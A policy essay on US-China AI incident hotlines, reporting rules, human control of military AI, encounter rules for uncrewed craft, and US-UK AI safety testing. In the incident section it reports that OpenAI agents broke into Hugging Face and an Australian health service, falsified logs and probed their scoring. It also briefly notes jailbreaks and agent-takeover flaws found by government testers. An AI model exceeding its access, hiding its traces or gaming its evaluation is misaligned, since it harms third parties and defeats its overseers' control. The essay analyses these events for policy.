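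To protect the line, Elmgren and Koh would keep it outside military control and use it regularly for non-urgent exchanges. In one option they describe, the State Department would run the American end with technical help from CAISI, while China's Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. This would also address the complaint in R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* that neither side has put technical experts in charge.

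Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes adding a military line for AI incidents because automated cyber exchanges could escalate before people can intervene, according to The Straits Times. In September the two governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If there are two lines, the civilian office will need a quick way to contact the military one, because an AI agent can move from a company's network to an army's. A military deputy, like the one at the American nuclear centre, would be a simple way to connect them.

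### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to EconoTimes, this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. The company learned of the access in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

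Most of the delay probably came before OpenAI knew. If it found out on 1 August, detection took 44 days and reporting took another 40. If it found out on 31 August, detection took 74 days and reporting took 10.

An incident channel between Australia and the United States would have made no difference during the weeks when OpenAI was unaware of the access. If OpenAI had told the US government as soon as it found out, and the US government had warned Australia the same day, Australia would have known 10 to 40 days sooner. But most of that gain would have come from OpenAI reporting faster. OpenAI could have contacted Australia directly just as quickly, so a channel between governments was hardly necessary in this case.

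A channel could still have helped if Australia had noticed something strange first. Australia could have used it to ask Washington whether an American developer was testing agents at the time, and the question might have led OpenAI to check its records before August. That would have sped up detection, which was probably the slowest step.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how this might work, because the victim knew about it first. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the platform had been Chinese, Beijing could have asked about the attack on 16 July, but Washington could not have given a reliable answer until 20 July. Before then, its most useful reply would have been that it did not know, had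 not ordered an attack and was asking the companies.

VOA reports that the agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A developer's records are the main evidence that a break-in was an accident, so a government relying on them needs to know whether the agent could have changed them. Explaining the agents' behaviour took longer still. On 26 August, six weeks after the attack, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation* (2026), which found that the attack seemed mainly motivated by the agents' efforts to understand how the exercise scored them. Governments should therefore expect an initial notice to describe what happened and an explanation to come later.

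### Who has to report, and how soon

Federal oversight of American AI developers still depends largely on voluntary cooperation, as Al-Sayed notes, but some U.S. states require developers to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit.

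California's law would probably not have covered the Medicare case, because loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face case is less clear, because the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Reports go to a state office, which may, but need not, pass them to the federal government. Fifteen days would also be far too long to wait for a report of an event that another country might mistake for an attack.

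A separate federal law from 2022 provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, under rules from the federal cybersecurity agency. The duty falls on the victim, so an American hospital would have to report an intrusion, but a company would not have to report that its agent had broken into a hospital abroad.

China's rules require faster reporting but have a similar gap. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and most other network operators within four. The rules deal mainly with harm to the operator's own network or data, so they don't clearly require a Chinese developer to report that its agent broke into someone else's. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Elmgren and Koh,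 who consider both countries' reporting systems underdeveloped.

For the channel to work, each country would need a reporting rule that applies to the developer, covers harm abroad and includes accidents during training and testing. The time limit for reporting should start when the developer has good reason to suspect an incident, not when it has finished investigating. One national office should receive the reports and have legal authority to share a limited version with the other government. The United States would almost certainly need a statute to do this, while China could probably do much of it by amending regulations.

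Elmgren and Koh advise against waiting for these systems to mature, because setting up a channel also takes time. That seems right, since a channel for asking questions is useful even without reporting laws. But Washington's warnings would at first depend on what companies chose to tell it.

### False alarms, exposed weaknesses and cover stories

Even a good detection system can produce mostly false alarms if serious incidents are rare. Suppose developers record 1,000 unusual events a year, of which ten are serious. Their monitoring catches nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50 events. If they report everything they flag, only nine of roughly 59 alerts, or 15 per cent, are serious. Officials who receive so many false alarms may start to ignore the hotline.

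Raising the threshold for sending an alert would reduce the number of alerts, but some serious incidents would go unreported. A better approach is to mark each notice with a level of confidence and let the sender correct or withdraw it without penalty. The receiver could then warn network defenders about a doubtful case without escalating it to a minister.

A warning can also expose the sender's own weaknesses. To protect its network, the victim needs to know which software flaw the agent used, but the same flaw may exist in thousands of systems in the sender's country. American officials would be especially wary of giving such details to Beijing, because China has required companies since 2021 to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Western researchers suspect that China's intelligence services get access to these reports. Beijing has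 a similar reason for caution, since American intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret for their own use.

The sender can reduce the danger by describing the agent's traffic and the affected addresses without explaining the method of entry. Defenders could then block the agent, though they couldn't repair the underlying flaw. Limiting disclosure in this way also suits current politics better. Trump said after the summit that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News, and Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. VOA reports that Triolo expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how well it protects such information.

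The hardest problem is that governments could lie over the channel. A government that orders a cyberattack could use it to blame the attack on a runaway AI agent. It could also ask about an invented break-in to find out what the other side can detect. A false accident report would be especially tempting if the victim had promised not to retaliate for accidents.

The victim can test the sender's claim of an accident by asking which accounts and servers the agent used and comparing the answer with its own logs. It can also ask the sender to stop the activity by a specific time. If the activity continues, the sender is either lying or not in control. If it stops, the sender was able to stop it, but the intrusion may still have been deliberate, because a spy who already has the files can leave. The victim should therefore treat an accident report as a reason to delay retaliation while it investigates,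 and should not promise forgiveness in advance. Other states will soon stop believing a state that repeatedly reports "accidents" in networks its spies would like to enter.

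## Human control and rules of conduct for military AI

Armed forces can agree in advance on which decisions people must make and how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, whereas an incident channel is for use after something has gone wrong. The United States and China have done a little of both. Their presidents reached understandings on human control in Lima in November 2024 and in Shenzhen in November 2026, and their armed forces have had written rules for encounters at sea since 2014.

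### The Lima and Shenzhen understandings

There are two official accounts of the Lima meeting, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). There is no written text on military AI from Shenzhen, so the last row of the table compares Bessent's words to CNBC, taken from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), with the closest remark in the Chinese account, as Global Times reported it.

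| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Identical wording |
| Lima, other military AI | A need to "consider carefully the potential risks" and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | A need to "seriously consider potential risks" and to show "a prudent and responsible attitude" |
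| Shenzhen | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Bessent) | The two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (Xi) |

Jake Sullivan told reporters that day that the two governments had never made the nuclear statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Agreeing on one identical sentence was an achievement given the state of nuclear diplomacy between them. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* noted that Washington had spent months trying to get Beijing to discuss nuclear arms at all, and that official talks on the subject had stalled.

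The sentence is also narrow. The presidents affirmed a need, which is weaker than a promise to act. They mentioned only "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, leaving out the systems that warn a leader of an attack and the equipment that carries out the leader's order. The sentence on other military AI is weaker still, since any government can call its own weapons programme prudent.

The Shenzhen understanding is harder to interpret because Bessent described it in more than one way. He first referred to "any military decisions", then added that AI must not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person to take part even when a drone selects which truck to hit, while the last would allow a general to order an offensive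 and leave the choice of every target to machines.

The first version can't be meant literally. Since the 1980s, American warships have carried guns that can automatically detect and shoot at incoming missiles, because a crew may have only seconds to react. No navy would give them up because of a televised remark. The narrower version is more plausible, but neither government has explained which operations are "major" or how much a person must do, as TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* pointed out.

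It is also unclear whether Xi agreed to anything new. Bessent doesn't speak for the armed forces. Xi's remark about human control was about AI in general, and he had used almost the same phrase at the White House in September, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint declaration reaffirming that nobody can win a nuclear war and planning a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the text in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) doesn't mention AI. Russia would have had to accept any such mention, so the omission proves little about what Trump and Xi told each other. Still, it leaves Bessent's interview as the only source on what the two presidents agreed.

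### A strike from sensor to launch

The table lists the steps of a hypothetical army strike on an enemy missile launcher hidden on the edge of a town, alongside their nuclear equivalents. The last column applies the Lima wording to nuclear weapons and Bessent's narrowest version to everything else.

| Step | Strike on the launcher | Nuclear strike | Must a person act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software spots a vehicle in drone video | Satellites and software report missile launches | No |
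| Identify | Software labels the vehicle a launcher | Software estimates how many missiles are coming and where they will land | No |
| Propose | Software ranks the target and picks a weapon | Software drafts options for the leader | No |
| Approve | An officer accepts the proposal | The leader decides | Yes for nuclear use; otherwise only when a "major" operation begins |
| Launch | A battery fires | Crews or machines carry out the order | No |
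| Guide | The missile picks out the vehicle in its last seconds | The missile flies to its target | No |

AI may therefore do nearly all the work, and the person who approves the strike sees only what the earlier steps produced. If the software has mistaken a fuel truck for a launcher, the officer's screen shows a launcher. The officer could check the drone video, but may have 50 more proposals waiting and a commander who wants the list finished.

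For *'Lavender'*, an investigation in +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its analysts checked targets independently. If the officers' account is right, a human approved every strike, and the procedure would satisfy all of Bessent's versions.

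A leader facing a nuclear warning also has little time. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and after officers have assessed the warning and briefed the leader, there may be ten minutes or less left to decide. Human judgement can still make a difference. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch.

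Petrov could overrule the computer because he had a second source of information and was willing to disbelieve the first. Modern software could combine satellite and radar data into a single assessment with a confidence score. That might well be more accurate on average, but an officer in Petrov's position would have no second source to check it against. Although he would still be in control in the sense of the Lima statement, he would be much less able to use that control.

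Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, similarly told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders in general could come to rely on AI recommendations under wartime pressure. He added that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war, and that governments should "do this homework before paying a terrible price".

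A stronger commitment would define what the person has to do. It could require that the person see evidence other than the software's verdict, have a minimum time to consider it except in self-defence, and be free to refuse. For nuclear weapons, it could cover attack warning and the execution of the order as well as the decision to use them. These requirements would be hard to verify from outside, because an inspector can confirm that a system has a control for human approval but not how carefully an officer thinks before using it.

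### What each country requires of itself

Two years before the Lima statement, the United States had made a broader commitment on nuclear weapons. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration undertook to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers the steps before and after the president's approval, which the Lima statement leaves out. A new president can replace a policy review, but Congress added some protection in the defence act it passed in December 2024. The act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action in carrying out the president's nuclear orders.

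China has published no comparable rule, and its main public commitment is not to use nuclear weapons first. In theory that makes human control easier, since a country that waits until it has been hit doesn't have to rely on satellite warnings. But Asia Financial reported that the Pentagon expected China to hold many of its weapons at higher readiness by 2030. If that means firing while enemy missiles are still in the air, China's leaders will depend on sensors and software much as American leaders do. The two governments could usefully extend the Lima sentence to "informing and executing", because Washington has already accepted those words for itself and Beijing would have to consider what they mean for its new warning systems.

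The rules on autonomous weapons are looser in both countries. Under a 2023 Pentagon directive, the people who command or operate autonomous weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This can mean approving each shot or only approving the mission in advance. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, so the 2023 wording may be replaced.

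Trump's memo can be read in two ways. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that AI systems in the field should be "robust, steerable, controllable", and *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the memo and an executive order from the same week as a turn towards caution. But the memo also tells the armed forces to adopt AI faster, and its standard for weapons is that they "respect the chain of command" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A drone could meet this standard without anyone approving its targets, as long as it attacked only where a general had sent it.

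Other American documents are less cautious. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg saw the text, and its report appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as a human starting each action, and it anticipates systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It gives enemies' progress in AI as one reason why the US "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Bessent told CNBC that human control had "nothing to do with competition", but the doctrine evidently links the two. Similarly, Liao told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its adversaries.

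The Pentagon replied to Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That may be true in 2026, but the doctrine is about later years, and the department is preparing for them. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "Autonomous Warfare Command", which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Earlier in the year, he refused to let Anthropic write a ban on fully autonomous weapons into its contract, insisting on any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Seven weeks after Hegseth announced the command in a speech at Quantico, Bessent described an agreement that AI should never be autonomous in major actions, which is compatible with the command only if "major" covers very little.

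China has stated its position mostly in papers submitted to United Nations talks. In 2018 it supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them by five features, all of which a weapon had to have. It had to be lethal, operate without human control from start to finish, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways its makers didn't expect. Armies have little use for a weapon they can't switch off, so a ban using this definition would prohibit almost no weapons that anyone wants to build. In a 2022 paper China distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time.

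Both governments can therefore sincerely endorse human control while meaning different things by it. The American standard requires a commander to have used judgement at some point, while the Chinese standard requires that somebody could have stopped the weapon. A swarm of drones that chooses its own targets for an hour, under an officer who can switch it off, could meet either standard.

### Rules for encounters

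Rules of conduct apply to what a ship or aircraft does, whether a person or a machine is steering it. They are attractive because a foreign navy can see on its own radar how close a boat came, but not how much judgement went into the decision.

The model for rules of conduct on military AI is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Their warships had shadowed and harassed each other throughout the 1960s. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The two governments agreed that ships watching the other side's vessels would keep far enough away not to endanger them. Crews were not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's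 ships, or to shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots were to approach ships with caution and not perform aerobatics over them. Each side would give three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger shipping.

The agreement didn't limit the size of either navy, and it set no minimum distance because negotiators couldn't agree on one. It worked mainly through an annual meeting at which naval officers privately reviewed the year's complaints. John Lehman, who ran the US Navy under President Reagan, said that incidents had become much rarer than in the 1960s. Relations between the two countries had also improved for part of that time, so the agreement can't account for the whole decline.

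It also could not stop deliberate collisions. In February 1988, two Soviet warships rammed the American ships Yorktown and Caron in the Black Sea. The American ships had entered Soviet-claimed waters to assert a right of passage that Moscow disputed. Both crews knew what they were doing, but rules for safe encounters work when neither side wants a collision.

The United States and China began with meetings and added rules much later. Their 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement set up regular consultations on safety at sea but contained no rules of conduct. In 2001 the Hainan collision killed a Chinese pilot. The two defence ministries agreed on rules of behaviour for ships that meet at sea only in 2014, in a non-binding memorandum, and added an annex for aircraft in 2015.

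In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had documented more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the decade before, even though the rules were in force throughout. American commanders said such interceptions became rarer after Biden and Xi met at Woodside that November, which suggests that Chinese pilots had been following orders that then changed.

Officers from both sides met again from 18 to 20 November 2026 in Shanghai, while the presidents were in Shenzhen. They reviewed how each side had applied the encounter rules that year and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times (2026). A separate working group on preventing crises had held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Chinese navy's summary of the Shanghai meeting does not mention uncrewed craft or list the topics for 2027. The forum already meets every year, so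 the two sides could add uncrewed craft to its agenda without a summit.

### Ships and aircraft without crews

The existing rules assume there is somebody on board. The international rules for preventing collisions at sea, on which the 2014 memorandum builds, require every vessel to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing". Under the US–China annex on aircraft, crews should avoid rude language and gestures. A captain who sees an uncrewed boat heading for his ship can't tell whether an operator on shore is steering it, the operator has lost the link, or the boat has been steering itself all along. If he calls it on the radio, he may get no answer.

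In *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. One measure they discuss is marking autonomous systems so that others can recognise them. An autonomous boat, for example, might show a particular light or broadcast a code. A captain who knows that a boat has no crew won't read hesitation or a sudden turn as a human decision, and will know that a warning shot may have no effect. Lauren Kahn argued again for an agreement on autonomous incidents in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023.

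Governments may not want to reveal that a boat is uncrewed, because that makes it tempting to steal. In December 2016 a Chinese naval ship picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines while the American survey ship that had launched it was nearby and its crew was asking for the drone back. China returned it five days later. A recovery rule could address this problem by requiring each side to leave the other's uncrewed craft alone unless they endanger shipping, and to return any it finds adrift. Governments would accept marking much more readily with such a rule. Both measures are meant for peacetime and would not survive the start of a war.

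The most useful rule would probably set a minimum distance for uncrewed craft. A boat travelling at 30 knots covers 500 metres in roughly half a minute, which barely gives a warship's crew time to shoot and leaves no time to ask anyone what is happening. If uncrewed boats had to stay five nautical miles from the other side's crewed warships, the captain would have ten minutes after one crossed that line to contact its owner, move away or fire a warning shot. States that promise "human control" assume there will be time for judgement, and this rule would provide it. An aircraft flying at 300 knots would cover the same distance in one minute, so air rules would need much larger distances. That is a serious problem in crowded places such as the Taiwan Strait, which is only about 70 nautical miles wide at its narrowest.

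Horowitz and Scharre also suggest keeping autonomous systems out of some areas. The best candidates are places where a misunderstanding would be most dangerous, such as the approaches to bases for nuclear-armed submarines. An underwater drone near such a base might be mapping the seabed or learning to follow the submarines that a country relies on to retaliate after an attack. An exclusion zone would greatly benefit the base's owner, but the other side would lose intelligence it currently collects, so the two sides would have to exchange zones of similar value. China has fewer submarines and bases, so it would worry more about each one.

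Rules for military machines can make sense even if the machines' software changes overnight, because the rules would apply to behaviour, which is easier to monitor than software. A government that signs a five-mile rule can write it into a boat's navigation system, which wouldn't break the rule to show off, as a young fighter pilot might. But one bad update could send an entire fleet across the line on the same morning, and the other side would probably take this for an attack. An agreement would need to include a contact who can be reached during such a failure and a duty to recall the craft.

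Another objection, that uncrewed craft need fewer rules because nobody dies when one is lost, is partly right. After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and neither side fired. Both crises would have been far more dangerous with a pilot on board. But a state that expects no retaliation has less reason to keep its distance, so such encounters could become common. And when a crewed ship faces an armed drone, the captain and crew are still in danger.

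### Places that neither side may attack

States can also agree not to attack certain targets, as India and Pakistan did in an agreement signed on 31 December 1988. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Pakistan feared that India would do the same to its nuclear plants. Each country promised not to undertake, encourage or take part in, "directly or indirectly", any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. These include reactors, plants that enrich uranium or make fuel, and stores of significant amounts of radioactive material.

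India and Pakistan must give each other the latitude and longitude of their nuclear installations every 1 January, and whenever there is a change. They have exchanged lists every year since 1992, and the exchange on 1 January 2026 was the 35th. The exchange went ahead after the Kargil war of 1999 and after the four days of air and missile strikes in May 2025, when the two governments were barely speaking. The practice has probably lasted because officials do little more than hand over a document in each capital.

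What the agreement has prevented is less clear. It provides for no inspections and the lists are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they are complete. Analysts reported that each country had left an enrichment plant off its first list. India has also had other reasons not to bomb a Pakistani reactor, including radioactive fallout and, since the 1990s, Pakistani nuclear weapons. The agreement's best-supported benefit is modest. In a crisis, each government knows which sites the other has promised not to attack, and neither could plausibly claim that it struck one of them without knowing what was there.

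To help prevent mistaken strikes, two governments could exchange lists of the coordinates of hospitals, dams and nuclear plants. Such lists would suit AI-assisted targeting unusually well, because software can instantly check every proposed strike against them and block any that match. Early in 2026 a strike hit an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon opened an investigation. NDTV reports that some targeting experts hope automation could reduce such errors, for instance by comparing targets with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. Both governments could test this rule before a war, which is rare for rules on military AI, by entering a listed site into their own systems and seeing whether the strike is blocked.

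An agreement between the United States and China would also need to cover the networks that control nuclear weapons, and the Indian and Pakistani model suits these badly. A network has no single latitude and longitude, and listing its parts would show the other side where to look for weaknesses. Some parts also serve conventional forces. The satellites that detect nuclear missiles can detect conventional ones too, so a promise not to interfere with them would protect an enemy's conventional defences in a war. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment has warned for years about mixing nuclear and conventional systems, because an attack meant to win a conventional battle could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. That danger is a reason to protect the satellites, but generals may refuse because the satellites would also help the enemy fight a conventional war.

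The wording would also have to change, because India and Pakistan banned actions "aimed at" causing damage. Spies who enter a nuclear command network only to read messages are not aiming to damage it, although the defender can't know that. An AI agent that accidentally enters the network during a company's test isn't acting for a government. A useful promise would ban entering the network for any purpose and make each government responsible for stopping agents that its companies run. Intelligence agencies in both countries would object to the ban, but responsibility for companies' agents would be easier to accept, since neither government gains anything from a stray agent in the other's nuclear command system.

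## Agreements among allies and between other pairs of states

The United States and China have discussed sharing their methods for testing AI. The United States and the United Kingdom went further in 2024, when their officials tested the same AI models before release and compared the results. Such cooperation is easier for allies because they already exchange intelligence and do not expect each other to exploit what they learn. But the United Kingdom has no major AI developer of its own, so its testers depend on foreign companies. In 2026 the US government began to influence when those testers could see new American models.

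### The 2024 memorandum

The British and US governments announced their AI institutes in November 2023, around the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. On 1 April 2024, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the memorandum's clauses, most of which use the non-binding phrase "intend to".

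| What the institutes intended | What is known to have followed |
|---|---|
| Develop a shared approach to testing, including methods and infrastructure | Tests of two unreleased models in late 2024, with each institute using its own questions |
| Run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model | Llama 3.1, with Singapore, in November 2024; Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
| Explore exchanges of staff | No known figures; the governments repeated the aim in 2025 |
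| Share information, within national laws and contracts | Joint public reports; outsiders can't see the private exchanges |
| Develop similar cooperation with other countries | A network of national institutes, which first met in November 2024 |

The joint test is the only promise in the UK-US memorandum that is easy to check. The institutes could have kept most of the others by holding meetings. In UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), Donelan presented the memorandum as a way to follow through on commitments made at Bletchley. It gave the institutes a reason to work together but did not provide any models for them to test.

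### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Companies supplied the models under separate arrangements with the American and British institutes. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release.

That autumn both institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and then tried to bypass its safeguards. In a typical hacking challenge, the model has to break into a deliberately flawed program and find hidden text, so the testers can easily tell whether it has succeeded.

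The American institute used 40 public challenges. Claude solved 32.5 per cent of them and the best comparison model solved 35 per cent, a difference of one challenge. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of which it had written itself and kept private, so Claude was unlikely to have seen the answers to those during training. On the challenges the institute considered suitable for a cybersecurity apprentice, Claude solved 36 per cent and the best comparison model solved 29 per cent.

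American testers got past Claude's safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering forbidden questions.

In December the institutes published a similar report on OpenAI's o1, which solved 45 per cent of the American institute's 40 challenges, including three cryptography problems that no comparison model had solved. Its other results were mostly close to those of earlier models. In both reports, the institutes warned that they had tested under time limits and that their findings didn't show whether a model was safe to release. The memorandum didn't set a level of danger at which a developer should hold a model back, so the institutes could only report their findings.

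In the test with Singapore, the three institutes put Meta's Llama 3.1 through the same exercises to see how much small differences in method changed the scores, rather than to look for dangerous abilities. One government can't rely on another's result until it knows how much of that result comes from the model and how much from the test.

### How the cooperation runs

The developer decides what the testers see. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, versions the public never saw, and internal security information. The researchers also had early versions of the safeguards and data from the classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic used the researchers' findings to change its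 defences.

OpenAI described similar work the same month. CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a browser on the customer's behalf. Together, the flaws let an attacker take control about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Developers get free testing by skilled attackers, a good reason to keep cooperating even though no law requires it.

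Test methods are easier to share than models. The British institute has published Inspect, its software for running tests, and the American institute has used it. With the same software, one institute can rerun the other's test and look for the cause of any difference in the results. Some test questions are kept private because a developer that obtained them could train its model to answer them, so the institutes still have to exchange those separately.

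Sharing results is harder, because the memorandum lets the institutes share only what national laws and their contracts allow. If a company has given CAISI a model in confidence, CAISI may need the company's permission before it tells UK AISI what it found. British testers would also need the right clearance for a biological test built on classified knowledge. The institutes' public reports give scores but leave out the details that would help an attacker.

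Exchanging staff avoids some of these difficulties. A tester who spends six months at the other institute learns how colleagues get a model to show its abilities, which a written method rarely captures. The UK government (2024) promised "expert personnel exchanges" in its press release, but the memorandum itself provided only for exploring them.

### New names in 2025

Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

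In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI its present name, which also drops the word "safety". He criticised earlier attempts to regulate AI and asked CAISI to guard against unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI might therefore have to oppose the rules of foreign governments, including Britain's, which its partner institute is part of.

The changes did little damage to the tests, because biology and hacking had been central to the 2024 reports and both governments still cared about them. The most important joint publication of 2026 is the institutes' test of Kimi K3's hacking ability. Moonshot AI has published the model's weights, so the institutes didn't need an American company's help or the US government's permission to study it. The two allies also have an obvious common interest in testing a Chinese model. Testing an American model is more delicate,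 because a bad result could embarrass an American company just before a release.

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

On 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, the US and UK governments signed a much broader memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The White House's text of the memorandum lists eight areas of cooperation on AI, and only the last concerns the two institutes.

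| Subject | What the two governments intend |
|---|---|
| Testing AI | Work towards best practice in measurement and standards; improve understanding of the most advanced models; exchange staff |
| Research | Fund joint work on medicine, fusion and space; share computing power |
| Trade and industry | Promote exports of chips, data centres and models; support the adoption of AI; train workers |

The AI section of the UK-US tech deal doesn't contain the word "safety", and its clause on the institutes is vaguer than the 2024 memorandum, which included a promise of at least one joint test. Most of the publicity concerned money. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that technology companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, mostly for AI infrastructure. The deal's memorandum commits neither government to spend anything,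 and either can leave with 180 days' notice.

The technology deal between the United States and Britain would become operative only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement. The United States paused the deal in December 2025, as British officials confirmed in Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). American officials were reportedly frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, its tax on digital services and its restrictions on food imports. Michael Kratsios of the White House said work would resume after "substantial progress" on trade, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*.

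Work on the US-UK technology deal partly restarted in February 2026, beginning with nuclear energy, according to the Financial Times. Reuters couldn't verify the report, which it summarized in *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*, carried by CNA. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti wrote in *СМИ: Британия и США возобновили работу по технологическому соглашению* (2026) that, according to the same report, the AI and quantum parts were not progressing.

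The memorandum also provided for a working group of ministers within six months of taking effect. When asked in Parliament about progress on the group, the British government said on 5 June only that ministers were still talking to the US administration (UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026)). The government could argue that the six months had never begun. In late October, Kirkwood still found the deal's future uncertain, with the digital tax dispute unresolved and some promised investments abandoned.

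The institutes nevertheless published their Kimi K3 test in July. They could work together without the Technology Prosperity Deal because they already had the 2024 memorandum, and the deal expressly does not affect existing agreements. If the governments had replaced the memorandum with the clause in the larger deal, a dispute over food standards could have removed the basis for the institutes' joint work.

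### Who sees a new model first

In 2026 American security policy became a bigger obstacle for the British institute than trade. An executive order in early June created a voluntary process that lets the US government examine certain models before other trusted partners do. The threshold for including a model is classified, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. On 12 June, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for "any foreign national", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company cut off access for all its customers to avoid breaking the order. The suspension was brief, but the wording RUSI quotes made no exception for an ally's testers.

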